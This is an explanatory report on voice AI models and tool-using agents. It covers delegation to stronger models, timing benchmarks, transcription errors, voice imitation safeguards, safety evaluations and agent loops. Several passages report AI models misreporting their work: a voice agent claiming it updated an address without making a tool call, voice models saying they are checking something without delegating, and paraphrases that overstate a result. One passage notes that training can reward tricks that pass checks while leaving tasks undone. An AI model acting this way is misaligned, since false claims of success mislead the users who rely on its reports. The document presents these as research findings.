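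When a request needs a web search, careful reasoning or other tools, the voice model passes it to a stronger model and keeps talking. This is called delegation. At launch, the stronger model was GPT‑5.5. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, GPT‑Live with delegation answered 75.2% of the questions, compared with 0.7% for Advanced Voice Mode, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*.

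The user may be waiting for the answer, so OpenAI prepares the stronger model in advance. When a call starts, the server opens a session with that model and has it process the instructions and the conversation so far. The session stays open throughout the call, so the model doesn't have to reprocess that material for each request.

When OpenAI compacts a conversation, it prepares a second copy of the voice model. This copy has to process the summary from scratch because the first copy's stored calculations for the earlier conversation no longer apply. It then catches up with what the speakers have said since, runs briefly alongside the first copy, and takes over. The same method lets OpenAI move a call to another server.

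### Separate messages from overlapping speech

The voice model doesn't need turns, but ChatGPT's on-screen conversation, its usage logs and parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure all work with separate messages from the user and the assistant. For example, a safety check may depend on whether a dangerous instruction came from the user or from the model.

A server divides continuous speech into messages using partial transcripts and the timing of each voice. Suppose the user says "send it to Dana", the assistant says "mm-hmm", and the user continues "no, to Dan". The "mm-hmm" should not split the user's sentence. If the assistant had instead asked "Dana Lee or Dana Park?", that question should be a separate message.

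The newest message is provisional, and its words, timing and even speaker can change as more speech arrives. The server makes the message final once one speaker has had the turn for long enough. The app can show the provisional version on screen and correct it later, but the logs must use the final one. Finalizing a message too early fragments the record, and waiting delays every feature that depends on it. Turn detectors involve much the same tradeoff, except that a wrong guess here doesn't cut the user off.

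Some safety checks must run during a conversation, before its record is final. The checks described in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) can redirect a reply, interrupt it or end the call. For delegated work, OpenAI relies on the safety training of the model that does the work.

### Passing a request to the stronger model

GPT‑Live delegates to a stronger model by generating a special marker. OpenAI says the marker in the developer version contains no description of the task. If developers run the stronger model themselves, their software has to work out the request from the transcript. Pipecat, a toolkit for building voice agents, sends the stronger model a transcript of everything said since the previous delegation. GPT‑Live may pick up a sarcastic tone or a second speaker, but a model working from this transcript can miss both, as in a chained system.

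The answer comes back to GPT‑Live as text. Developers can mark it as something to say aloud or as background for later replies. OpenAI trained GPT‑Live to paraphrase text meant for speaking to fit the conversation. LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, advises developers who need exact wording to use a chained system.

Researchers have tried other ways of returning the answer. Hu and colleagues, at Nvidia, trained their voice model to say something like "let me pull that up", wait, and repeat the stronger model's answer word for word. MoshiRAG, an extension of Moshi, compresses the answer and adds it to the user's audio stream. Go and colleagues argue that this can distort exact figures and that the model may treat the added material as something the user said. Their system gives the voice model the full text in a single step.

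That step has to fit into one 80-millisecond frame. Without added text, the model needs about 35 milliseconds per frame. Adding 256 tokens raises this to 62 milliseconds, which fits, but adding 600 raises it to 86, which would delay the next frame.

A voice model can also fail to delegate. Nvidia's model generated its marker for 92% to 97% of the requests that needed a tool, depending on the type of request. The stronger model never received the rest. The user may not notice, because a voice model can say "I'm checking that" without delegating anything. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* warns developers about this and recommends telling the model not to guess the result while it waits.

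### How much the timing has improved

OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT‑Live‑1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT‑Realtime‑2.1, the company's turn-based model for developers. The language-learning company Speak, an early customer, found that GPT‑Live‑1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems did. In OpenAI's comparisons, people preferred GPT‑Live‑1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time after five- to ten-minute conversations.

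In an independent comparison, He and colleagues played the same synthetic speech to seven systems in August and September 2026. The table gives the percentage of items each system passed, for six of the seven.

| System | Waits through a 1.5-second pause | Replies on time | Continues after the user's "mhm" | Responds to an interruption | All timing items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑Live‑1 | 77 | 97 | 97 | 93 | 86 |
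| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 46 | 96 | 83 | 100 | 77 |
| GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 | 87 | 93 | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| PersonaPlex | 75 | 18 | 77 | 93 | 68 |
| Chained system | 0 | 100 | 100 | 23 | 49 |
| Moshi | 29 | 4 | 70 | 36 | 41 |

The last column also includes a test of whether the system makes backchannels. The chained system gets a perfect score for continuing after "mhm" only because it doesn't listen while it speaks.

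GPT‑Live's lead depends partly on a slow connection. He et al. timed each system from the user's end, where GPT‑Live's speech arrived about 1.5 seconds late. If the model started talking 0.3 seconds into a pause, the user heard it at 1.8 seconds, after the pause had ended, so the test did not count it as a false start. When the researchers removed the delay by using the clock on GPT‑Live's server, they found that the model spoke during 28 of the 30 pauses, and its overall timing score fell from 86% to 56%. On a faster connection, users would probably hear it talk over them more often.

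The 56% score may be too low. The test failed any reply that began more than 50 milliseconds early, although people often start earlier than that. The researchers had also instructed GPT‑Live to correct grammar on request, which may have made it more likely to speak, and some of its remarks during pauses were unrequested corrections. The 56% can't be compared with the scores of Gemini and GPT‑Realtime, because their servers don't report a clock. GPT‑Realtime used a half-second silence limit like the chain's, so it may have passed most of the pause items only because its replies arrived so late.

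Google's Gemini Live also ran with a half-second silence limit in this test, and it spoke during more than half of the pauses. PersonaPlex, which anyone can download, waited through as many pauses as GPT‑Live, within the margin of error, and used backchannels more often. But it answered far fewer of the test's spoken questions, and its typical reply came after 3.3 seconds, compared with 0.07 seconds on Full-Duplex-Bench. The times differ partly because He and colleagues left early replies out of the 3.3-second figure.

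OpenAI replaced GPT‑Live‑1 with GPT‑Live‑1.1 for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October 2026 and offered it to developers on 19 November. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) lists better pronunciation in several languages, a steadier accent when the model switches between them, and more accurate handling of letters and digits, but gives no test scores. These changes concern what the model hears and how it sounds, rather than when it speaks.

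OpenAI also introduced a standby mode for both versions. Developers normally pay $0.05 a minute, even when nobody is talking. With standby, they can set the model to stop after 5 to 60 seconds of silence, and the price falls to $0.02 a minute until someone speaks.

### Directing agents by voice

The model that receives a delegated request can be an agent. By August 2026, people could control their computers and coordinate several agents by voice in ChatGPT's desktop app. A user might say "move last year's invoices into the tax folder" and keep talking about something else while an agent moves the files.

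OpenAI's September announcement includes a short program that connects GPT‑Live to Codex, its coding agent. The program gives Codex read-only access to a folder of code and instructions to answer in two short spoken sentences. Codex might examine dozens of files to find a bug, but GPT‑Live would receive only those two sentences, which it would paraphrase. GPT‑Live would have to delegate again to answer a follow-up question about the code.

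The same is true of pictures. The version of GPT‑Live for developers does not accept images, so a stronger model has to examine the screen and describe it in text. If the description leaves out an error message, GPT‑Live cannot mention it.

Speech makes it easy to interrupt an agent's report without stopping its work. If the user says "wait, not those invoices", the voice may stop at once while the agent keeps moving files. OpenAI leaves each application to decide whether the work should finish or stop. The application also has to discard results from outdated requests and check that the user has approved an action. A spoken approval may be just "yes", so the software has to match it to the right question using a transcript that may contain mistakes.

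### When the voice misreports the work

When a voice model delegates work to a stronger model, the user hears the voice model's account of the result, whereas in a typed chat the user usually reads the words of the model that did the work. If the stronger model returns "payment of $480 scheduled for Friday, not yet confirmed by the bank" and the voice model tells the user "I've paid the plumber", the user will wrongly believe the payment has gone through, even though the stronger model made no mistake.

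An interruption can also cause a misunderstanding about what the user has heard. According to LiveKit, when its software cuts off the sound, GPT‑Live's context still contains the whole reply. If the user interrupts after "the payment is scheduled" and doesn't hear that the bank hasn't confirmed it, GPT‑Live may later respond as if they had.

Go and colleagues come closest to measuring how often the right answer gets lost between the two models. For each question, they checked whether the text supplied to the voice model contained the right answer and whether the spoken reply was right. The table shows the percentages when GPT‑4.1 supplied the text. The figures for MoshiRAG come from its developers.

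| Questions | MoshiRAG: text right | MoshiRAG: speech right | Context Spanning: text right | Context Spanning: speech right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 86.8 | 78.2 | 91.1 | 83.8 |
| Web Questions (general knowledge) | 77.7 | 68.9 | 79.4 | 66.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.8 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 67.4 |

Accuracy fell at the last step in every case, by 7 to 28 points. The true losses may be larger, since a voice model sometimes answers correctly from its own knowledge when the text is wrong. Supplying the full text seems to have helped with mathematics, where one changed digit makes the answer wrong, but not with Web Questions. Both systems are small research models built on Moshi, so these figures can't be applied to GPT‑Live.

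Tests of larger systems do not isolate this step. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores tool calls and spoken answers separately, and a system loses marks if it does the right work but reports it badly. OpenAI ran both parts on GPT‑Live‑1. But the two scores follow different rules, so the difference between them reveals little. GPT‑Realtime, for instance, got 60% for its tool calls and 79% for its spoken answers. EVA-Bench scores faithfulness, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments GPT‑5.2 scored only 48% using text alone, so that score must reflect many errors unrelated to speech. The experiments by He and colleagues did not test tool use.

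A direct test would take the cases where the stronger model did the work correctly and count how often the voice contradicted the result or left out something important. None of these tests reports such a figure for GPT‑Live. OpenAI advises developers to check the booking record separately from the audio the user heard, because the booking can succeed even if the user never hears the result.

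## What goes wrong in spoken conversation

A spoken request can go wrong before the model starts to answer it. The system may mishear a word or even transcribe sentences that nobody said.

### Invented speech

The best-studied example is Whisper, a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released in 2022. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through it in spring 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Many of the transcripts were highly accurate, but 187 (1.4%) contained phrases or whole sentences with no basis in the audio. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper changed a few of the words and added a sentence about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl.

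To find such cases, the researchers ran every recording through Whisper twice and checked the differences by hand. Whisper tends to transcribe real speech the same way both times, while invented text usually changes. In the second transcript of the bread recording, the extra sentence was about egg wash. This method misses any invented text that appears in both transcripts, so the true rate may be higher than 1.4%.

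Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. Some added violence, such as a killing in a story about a boy and an umbrella. Others made up names, family relationships or illnesses, which could do damage in a doctor's notes or a court record.

Whisper writes a transcript token by token, much as a chatbot writes a reply, using both the sound and the words it has already written. When a recording contains little speech, it can produce plausible text that nobody said. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with long stretches of silence, so it was more likely to misquote people with aphasia, who often pause this way and already have trouble making themselves understood.

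If a recording contains no speech, any text in the transcript is an error. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such recordings, often a phrase typical of video subtitles. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.9% for the same model on their own test set. They cut this to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The gap between 40% and 87% suggests that the rate depends heavily on which sounds researchers test.

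Newer models have the same fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three recent speech-to-text systems produced text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. The paper's own model, trained to account for uncertainty in the signal, did so for 4.5%. Users of voice products probably encounter these errors less often than the tests did, because many products check for speech before transcribing.

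### How one misheard letter can end a task

Suppose a caller wants to move a flight to Friday. The airline's voice agent has to confirm the caller's surname and six-character booking code before it can open the booking. The code is KB7T4M, but the agent hears KD7T4M.

The agent makes a tool call with the wrong code, and the database returns no match. The agent asks the caller to spell the code, and the caller says "K, B as in boy, seven". If the agent hears the B correctly but drops another character, or combines the two attempts wrongly, the search fails again. Even if there is a free seat on Friday and the agent knows the fare rules perfectly, it can't use either without opening the booking.

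Even a low error rate per character causes many failures. If the agent hears each character correctly 97% of the time, it gets all six characters right only 83% of the time (0.97 to the power of 6). A second attempt would raise this to about 97% if the errors were independent, but they usually aren't, because the caller has the same accent and the same bad line both times.

The airline could accept codes that are off by one character, but this would make it easier for a stranger to get into someone's booking. Having the caller type the code is safer. Developers can also give GPT‑Live‑1 a list of words to expect, which helps with product names but not with random codes. GPT‑Live‑1.1's better handling of letters and digits may help more with those.

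### Voice agents and text agents on the same tasks

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such problems matter over a whole call. It took 278 customer-service tasks from an existing test of text agents and had voice agents do them by phone. The tasks involve a shop, an airline and a telecom company. In one, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address.

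A language model plays the customer, and a text-to-speech program gives it one of seven voices. The agent has to follow the company's rules and make tool calls that change a simulated database. At the end, software compares the database with the correct result. An agent that changed the wrong order fails the task, even if it was polite and quick.

The researchers ran every task under two conditions. In the "clean" condition, the caller has an American accent, there is no background noise, and nobody interrupts. In the "realistic" condition, callers have various accents, traffic or chatter in the background, and a connection that sometimes drops out. These callers also cough, interrupt, say "mm-hmm", and tell someone else in the room to hold on.

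GPT-5, which worked in text and reasoned before answering, completed 85% of the tasks. The best voice agent, from xAI, completed 51% in clean audio and 38% in realistic audio. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 completed 49% and 35%, and Google's Gemini Live 2.5 completed 31% and 26%.

Mishearing explains only part of this gap. GPT-4.1, a text model that answers without reasoning first, completed 54% of the tasks, barely more than the best voice agent in clean audio. Much of the difference between 85% and 51% may therefore come from how little time a spoken conversation leaves for reasoning.

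Ray and colleagues added the parts of the realistic condition one at a time to the 114 shop tasks to see which reduced task completion the most. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| With noise | 40 | 67 | 46 |
| With varied accents | 44 | 60 | 30 |
| With interruptions, coughs and asides | 33 | 57 | 52 |
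| All of these | 30 | 45 | 39 |

Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points but barely changed the score of Google's. Each score is based on 114 tasks, so differences of less than about 12 points could be due to chance. This may be why xAI's agent appears to do better with every problem at once than with accents alone. The accents also came from a text-to-speech program, so Ray and colleagues call these results indicative rather than definitive.

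OpenAI had found a much smaller effect in 2024, when it tested GPT‑4o with 27 English voices from a wide range of countries. The model did slightly worse than with OpenAI's own preset voices, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the test used general-knowledge and common-sense questions. A model can often answer "what is the capital of Australia?" even if it mishears a vowel, but a surname with one wrong letter will not match the customer's record.

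The telecom tasks were especially hard for two of the voice agents. Google's completed 20% of them and OpenAI's 28% in clean audio, compared with 58% for xAI's and 90% for GPT-5. In these tasks, the customer can also take actions, and the agent may have to give directions. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a newer test of voice agents, reports that even text agents lost 18 to 25 points when they had to guide a user instead of acting alone.

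Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed calls, all on tasks that text agents could do or that voice agents could do in clean audio. The voice agent made the first serious mistake in 77 of them, and the simulated customer did in the other 14. Of the agents' mistakes, 29 were errors of logic, 26 were transcription errors, and in 12 the agent made something up. In one call, the agent told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having made a tool call.

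Identity checks were the biggest obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them letter by letter, and some stopped responding after several failed attempts. Others completed one part of a request but not the rest.

Agents that were better at the tasks were not consistently better at conversation. OpenAI's agent always responded to the caller, but it ignored only 6% of coughs, "mm-hmms" and remarks meant for someone else. xAI's agent ignored 57% of these sounds, but it interrupted the caller nearly once per turn (a rate of 84%).

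Real calls could go better or worse than these. The simulated customers were more patient than most people and never forgot their order numbers. The test also covered only English and excluded chained systems, in which a stronger text model could have done the reasoning.

All three voice agents date from December 2025 to February 2026. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT‑Live‑1 ranked first on Tau3, a later version of the test that covers the same three industries. OpenAI also tested it on 97 banking tasks, which require the agent to look up information and use account tools. GPT‑Live‑1 delegated to GPT‑6 Astra, so its rank reflects the two models together. Delegation should reduce the logical errors, but it can't do much about a misheard booking code, because the transcript would contain the wrong letter.

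### Speaking in the user's voice

A model that generates sound can also say the right words in the wrong voice. While testing GPT‑4o in 2024, OpenAI found rare cases in which the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. In a recording OpenAI released, the model is answering a tester when it shouts "No!" and continues in a voice much like the tester's.

A speech-to-speech model can imitate the user's voice because it predicts what sound comes next, and its context contains the user's voice as well as its own. In a recorded conversation, the other person often speaks next, so a model that fails to stop at the end of its turn may go on to generate the user's next line in the user's voice. Text models can make the same mistake by writing the user's next message, but few people would find that as unsettling.

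As a precaution, OpenAI used only preset voices recorded with actors. It put a sample of the chosen voice in the model's instructions and trained the model on replies in that voice. It also ran a classifier, a separate program that compared the voice with the chosen preset as the model spoke and blocked the output if they didn't match.

The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests (a recall of 1.0). Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4% to 5% of its alarms were false. That share could be much larger in ordinary use, where imitation is rare. If half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, the classifier would also have stopped about four of every 100 normal conversations in English. At that rate, if one real conversation in 10,000 contained a wrong voice, it would stop about 400 normal conversations for each imitation it caught.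 OpenAI did not describe its test in these terms, but it acknowledged that the system disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary.

For GPT‑Live, testers again tried to get the model to imitate people. They tested it without the surrounding safeguards, and in the first round it had no safety training. OpenAI reports that the model complied with company policy on voice cloning and impersonation from the start, so the testers concentrated on other risks, such as sexual content and self-harm. The company gives no figures for impersonation, so it is hard to tell how rare a failure the testers could have detected.

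These safeguards apply only to OpenAI's own products. One way to check whether a machine produced a suspicious voice message is to look for an audio watermark, a pattern the developer adds to the sound that people can't hear but a detection program can find. The pattern has to survive compression, background noise and re-recording, which is difficult because compression is designed to discard what people can't hear. A codec like Mimi, which keeps only 1,100 bits per second, may leave little of it. A missing watermark also doesn't show that the voice is human, since a criminal can use a program that doesn't add one. The GPT‑Live system card does not mention a watermark.

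Voice input raises a privacy problem too, because a model may recognize a speaker or infer things about them from their voice. OpenAI trained GPT‑4o to refuse to identify people by voice, and the share of such requests it correctly refused rose from 83% to 98%. The model also had to refuse questions such as how intelligent a speaker is, and to hedge answers to others, such as where an accent is from. It handled 84% of these questions correctly, up from 60%.

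### Safety scores on real and synthetic requests

OpenAI ran two sets of tests on GPT‑Live's answers to risky requests. One used recordings from people who had agreed to share their conversations, with personal information removed. The other used requests that OpenAI generated from its own safety policies and turned into speech. The table compares GPT‑Live‑1 with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

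| Category | Real requests: old | Real requests: GPT‑Live‑1 | Synthetic requests: old | Synthetic requests: GPT‑Live‑1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

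In similar tests of its text models, OpenAI has another language model check each answer against the company's policies, and the score is the share of answers that comply. If the voice scores work the same way, GPT‑Live‑1's answers violated the policies for 3% of the real requests about illicit behavior, compared with 26% for its predecessor. These percentages don't apply to everyday use, because OpenAI chose difficult requests.

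The real requests also favor the new model, because OpenAI built the set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled badly. If two models are equally safe but make mistakes on different requests, a test made from the first model's mistakes will make the second look safer. This effect may explain some of the improvement in the table, although the rise from 0.74 to 0.97 is probably too large for it to explain fully.

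On real requests involving emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to or dependence on the chatbot, GPT‑Live‑1 scored 0.82, down from its predecessor's 0.88, even though the selection should have helped it. OpenAI calls the fall slight and not statistically significant. By a standard calculation, a fall of this size would be significant if each model had answered more than about 270 requests, so the set was probably smaller than that. With 200 requests, for instance, the result would be compatible with anything from a drop of 13 points to a gain of one. The test therefore doesn't establish whether the new model is worse in this respect.

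On synthetic requests, the emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. The two results can both be right because the requests differ. A synthetic request might be a single clear statement, such as a user saying they no longer need friends because they have the chatbot. According to OpenAI, real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing the model toward an unsafe answer. Someone might talk to a chatbot about work every evening for a month and gradually stop calling a friend, without saying anything that a safety policy describes. The real conversations are the better guide to a problem that develops this slowly, even if there are few of them.

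Free users get a smaller model, GPT‑Live‑1 mini. On real requests, its score for illicit behavior rose from 0.60 to 0.94, but its score for emotional reliance stayed at 0.78. That was lower than the larger model's score, as was its 0.84 for mental health. These figures are for the models of July 2026. GPT‑Live‑1.1 has its own system card, listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

Training can change this behavior considerably, at least in text. OpenAI reported in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that when it updated ChatGPT's default text model in October 2025, the model's score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976. These scores can't be compared with GPT‑Live's because the two tests used different requests.

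### Whether a voice makes people more attached

A warm voice that answers at once might create more attachment than text. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested this in a four-week randomized trial published in 2025. They assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. The researchers asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

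In the first version of the paper, people who used voice were on average less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, though this advantage shrank among the heaviest users. A revised version reported no significant effects from the assigned conditions, so the trial did not show that voice is worse than text.

People who chose to use the chatbot for longer did worse on all four measures, whichever version they had. This finding has attracted the most attention, but the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use the chatbot more, or both.

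Every participant in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than going without. Four weeks is also short for studying attachment, and many participants talked to the chatbot because the study required it rather than for company. In a separate analysis of ChatGPT conversations published at the same time, OpenAI found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group of people. Serious harm to such a group could easily go unnoticed in an average over 981 participants.

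The 2025 trial also used voices from an older, turn-based system. If GPT‑Live's more natural timing makes people more attached, the trial could not have detected it.

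## How a model takes actions

Developers turn a model into an agent by having software run its tool calls and return the results to it in a loop. The voice agent that told a customer it had updated a shipping address never made a tool call, so the address did not change.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent runs this loop. Other agents follow much the same steps:

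1. Software assembles the input: the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the history so far.
2. The model generates output from this input.
3. If the output contains a tool call, the software checks whether the user's settings allow it, runs it, adds the call and its result to the history, and returns to step 1.
4. If the output contains no tool call, the software shows it to the user as a message and stops.
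5. The software also stops if the loop reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

Limits on how many steps a model can take vary widely. OpenAI's sample program for controlling a desktop stops after 20 responses from the model, while some of the company's tests of Operator allowed 400 steps.

Step 4 doesn't check the work. The loop ends when the model writes a message instead of a tool call, and that message may be an accurate report, a question or a false claim of success. Developers can add their own check. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model must open a section of a web page and report a pickup code, and the program confirms that the section is open before it prints the answer.

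In simplified form, Codex describes its main tool to the model like this:

```
Tool:    shell
Purpose: run a command and return its output
Inputs:  command (required), working folder, time limit
```

In Bolin's example, a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file, and the model first makes this call:

```
Tool:    shell
Inputs:  command = "cat README.md"
         working folder = "/Users/mbolin/code/codex5"
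ID:      call_8675309
```

The command `cat` prints a file. Codex runs it and adds the text of the README to the history under the same ID, which ties the result to the call. The model can now write another call to edit the file.

Each pass through the loop sends the whole history again. If the first input has *P* tokens and every step adds *d* more, then *n* passes send a total of

*n* × *P* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

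If the first input has 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, 100 passes send 5.95 million tokens in total, though the last input has only 109,000. Caching avoids most of the repeated computation, and Bolin says it makes the computation grow in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. But the provider can reuse its earlier work only if the new input begins exactly as the old one did. So when a user switches folders, Codex adds a note at the end of the input and leaves the outdated one in place. An early version of Codex sometimes listed the same tools in a different order, which prevented the provider from reusing the cache.

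### Filing expenses from a folder of receipts

A consultant comes back from Lisbon with four files in a folder and asks an agent to file the expenses, but not to submit the report until the consultant has approved the total. The agent can read files and call the company's expense system. A run might go like this:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List files in "Lisbon" | hotel.pdf, taxi.jpg, dinner.jpg, dinner-2.jpg |
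| 2 | Read hotel.pdf | Two nights, €310.00 |
| 3 | Read taxi.jpg | Image of a receipt for €18.50 |
| 4 | Read dinner.jpg | Image of an itemized bill for €46.20 |
| 5 | Read dinner-2.jpg | Image of a card slip for €46.20, same restaurant and evening |
| 6 | Create report "Lisbon" | Draft report R-88 |
| 7 | Add to R-88: €310.00, category "Lodging", hotel.pdf | OK |
| 8 | Add to R-88: €18.50, category "Taxi", taxi.jpg | Error: categories are Lodging, Transport, Meals |
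| 9 | Add to R-88: €18.50, category "Transport", taxi.jpg | OK |
| 10 | Add to R-88: €46.20, category "Meals", dinner.jpg and dinner-2.jpg | OK |
| 11 | Get report R-88 | Three items, €374.70, draft |

The model then writes a message instead of a tool call. It gives the total, explains that it treated the card slip as a second record of the same dinner, and asks whether to submit. The loop stops. When the consultant says yes, it starts again with the full history plus this answer, and the model makes one more call:

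| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Submit report R-88 | Waiting for manager's approval |

The model chose this sequence of steps, which nobody had programmed. After reading the two dinner files, it decided to combine them, and it took step 9 because of the error message in step 8.

That error was harmless because the expense system rejected the call. If the model had read the taxi receipt as €13.50, the system would have returned "OK", and step 11 would have shown a report totalling €369.70. If it had entered the card slip as another meal, the total would have been €420.90, again without an error message. The consultant could have caught either mistake only by comparing the report with the receipts.

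### From a text browser to training on whole tasks

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was an early model that acted in a loop. It wrote commands to a text-only browser, such as to search, follow a link or quote a passage. OpenAI trained it to imitate people using the same browser, then used a reward model to pick the best of several answers. Judges preferred these to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

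ReAct (2022), from researchers at Princeton University and Google, had a model write a line of reasoning between actions, such as "the drawer is empty, so I should try the cabinet". This took no extra training, only a few worked examples in the input. In a text game about household chores, the model's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of an earlier agent that had learned by imitation.

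Toolformer (2023), from Meta, learned when a tool was worth calling. The researchers had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those that made the next words easier to predict. In "12 chairs at $45 each cost $540", for instance, a calculator's result makes "$540" easy to predict. They kept a call if

*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*

Here *L*⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following words when it has the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with the call but no result. The threshold *τ* sets how much a call must reduce the error to count as useful. The model then trained on the text with the useful calls included. It could not feed the result of one tool into another, which even the Lisbon report requires.

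Long tasks are hard because mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from an error, it finishes a 50-step task only 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it finishes 90% of the time (0.998 to the power of 50). A model trained by imitation gets little practice at such repairs, because demonstrations mostly show people doing things correctly.

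Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its own attempts turn out, provides this practice. The model tries the same task many times in a sandbox, and a program checks each outcome, for example by running a test suite or comparing an expense report with the correct one. In one common method, the training signal for attempt *i* depends on how its score *r*ᵢ compares with the group's average:

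*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − average(*r*)

Suppose each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each successful attempt +0.75 and each failed one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely, including any the model wrote to correct a mistake, and makes the tokens in the failed attempts less likely.

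Operator's training combined the two approaches. According to OpenAI, supervised learning, which includes imitating human demonstrations, taught the model to read screens and click accurately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events. OpenAI did not report how much each stage contributed. Reinforcement learning's need for an automatic check probably helps explain why agents became useful for programming sooner than for office work, since running a program's tests is easier than grading a memo. This training also rewards anything that passes the check, including a trick that leaves the task undone.

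### Services, code and screens

An agent can act by calling a service, by running code or by operating a screen.

| | Calls to a service | Code and terminal commands | Screen control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | The data the service returns | Text output, error messages and file contents | Screenshots |
| What it can change | Whatever the service's functions allow | Whatever the sandbox or user account allows | Whatever a person could change from that screen |
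| Typical error | A wrong function or a wrong value | A valid command that affects too much | A missed click or misread text |

**Calls to a service.** The expense system in the Lisbon example offers a few functions, such as adding an item. Developers once had to write a separate connection between each service and each AI product. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these connections. A company runs an MCP server for its service. Any compatible app can then get a list of tools from that server, put their descriptions in the model's context, and send the model's calls back to the server. ChatGPT agent's connectors also supported MCP, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalog hosted by MIT.

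A model knows a new tool only from its name, description and list of inputs, and these can be wrong. In Bolin's example, an MCP tool is named "get-forecast" but described as providing weather alerts for a US state, and its required inputs are a latitude and a longitude. This is probably a mistake in a simplified example, but a model that needed tomorrow's temperature would have to guess whether the tool could supply it. An agent's usual limits also may not apply to MCP tools. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and each MCP server has to enforce its own restrictions.

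**Code and terminal commands.** A short program can rename 300 files in one step, while a service that handles one file at a time would need hundreds of calls. But a small error in a program can also do a lot of damage. The command `rm -rf "$FOLDER"/*` deletes everything inside the folder named by the variable FOLDER. If an earlier step failed to set the variable, the command applies to the top level of the disk instead. A successful deletion normally prints nothing, so the output doesn't show whether the command removed the right files.

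**Screen control.** Many programs offer no functions for other software to call, so an agent can use them only as a person would. Anthropic's developer reference page *Computer use tool* describes 17 actions available to Claude. To search the web, the model might click at the point (640, 60), type "pictures of cats" and take a screenshot, all in one response. The developer's software performs the actions in order and returns "OK" for the click and the typing, then an image of the screen. The "OK" means only that the click happened, not that it hit the search box. If an action fails, the software skips the rest, because text typed after a failed click could go into the wrong field.

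Some missed clicks come from a mismatch in scale. Software often shrinks a screenshot before sending it, and the model gives its coordinates in the smaller picture. The software then has to convert them:

screen position = model's position × (screen width ÷ screenshot width)

If a screen is 2,560 pixels wide and its screenshot is shrunk to 1,280, a button 600 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot is 1,200 pixels from the left edge of the screen. Unless the coordinate is doubled, the click will land at 600. The same applies to vertical positions. Shrinking also removes detail. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a very high-resolution display, which becomes about 5 pixels wide in a typical screenshot. Some dropdown menus do not appear in browser screenshots, so the model can't find options that a person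 at the screen would see.

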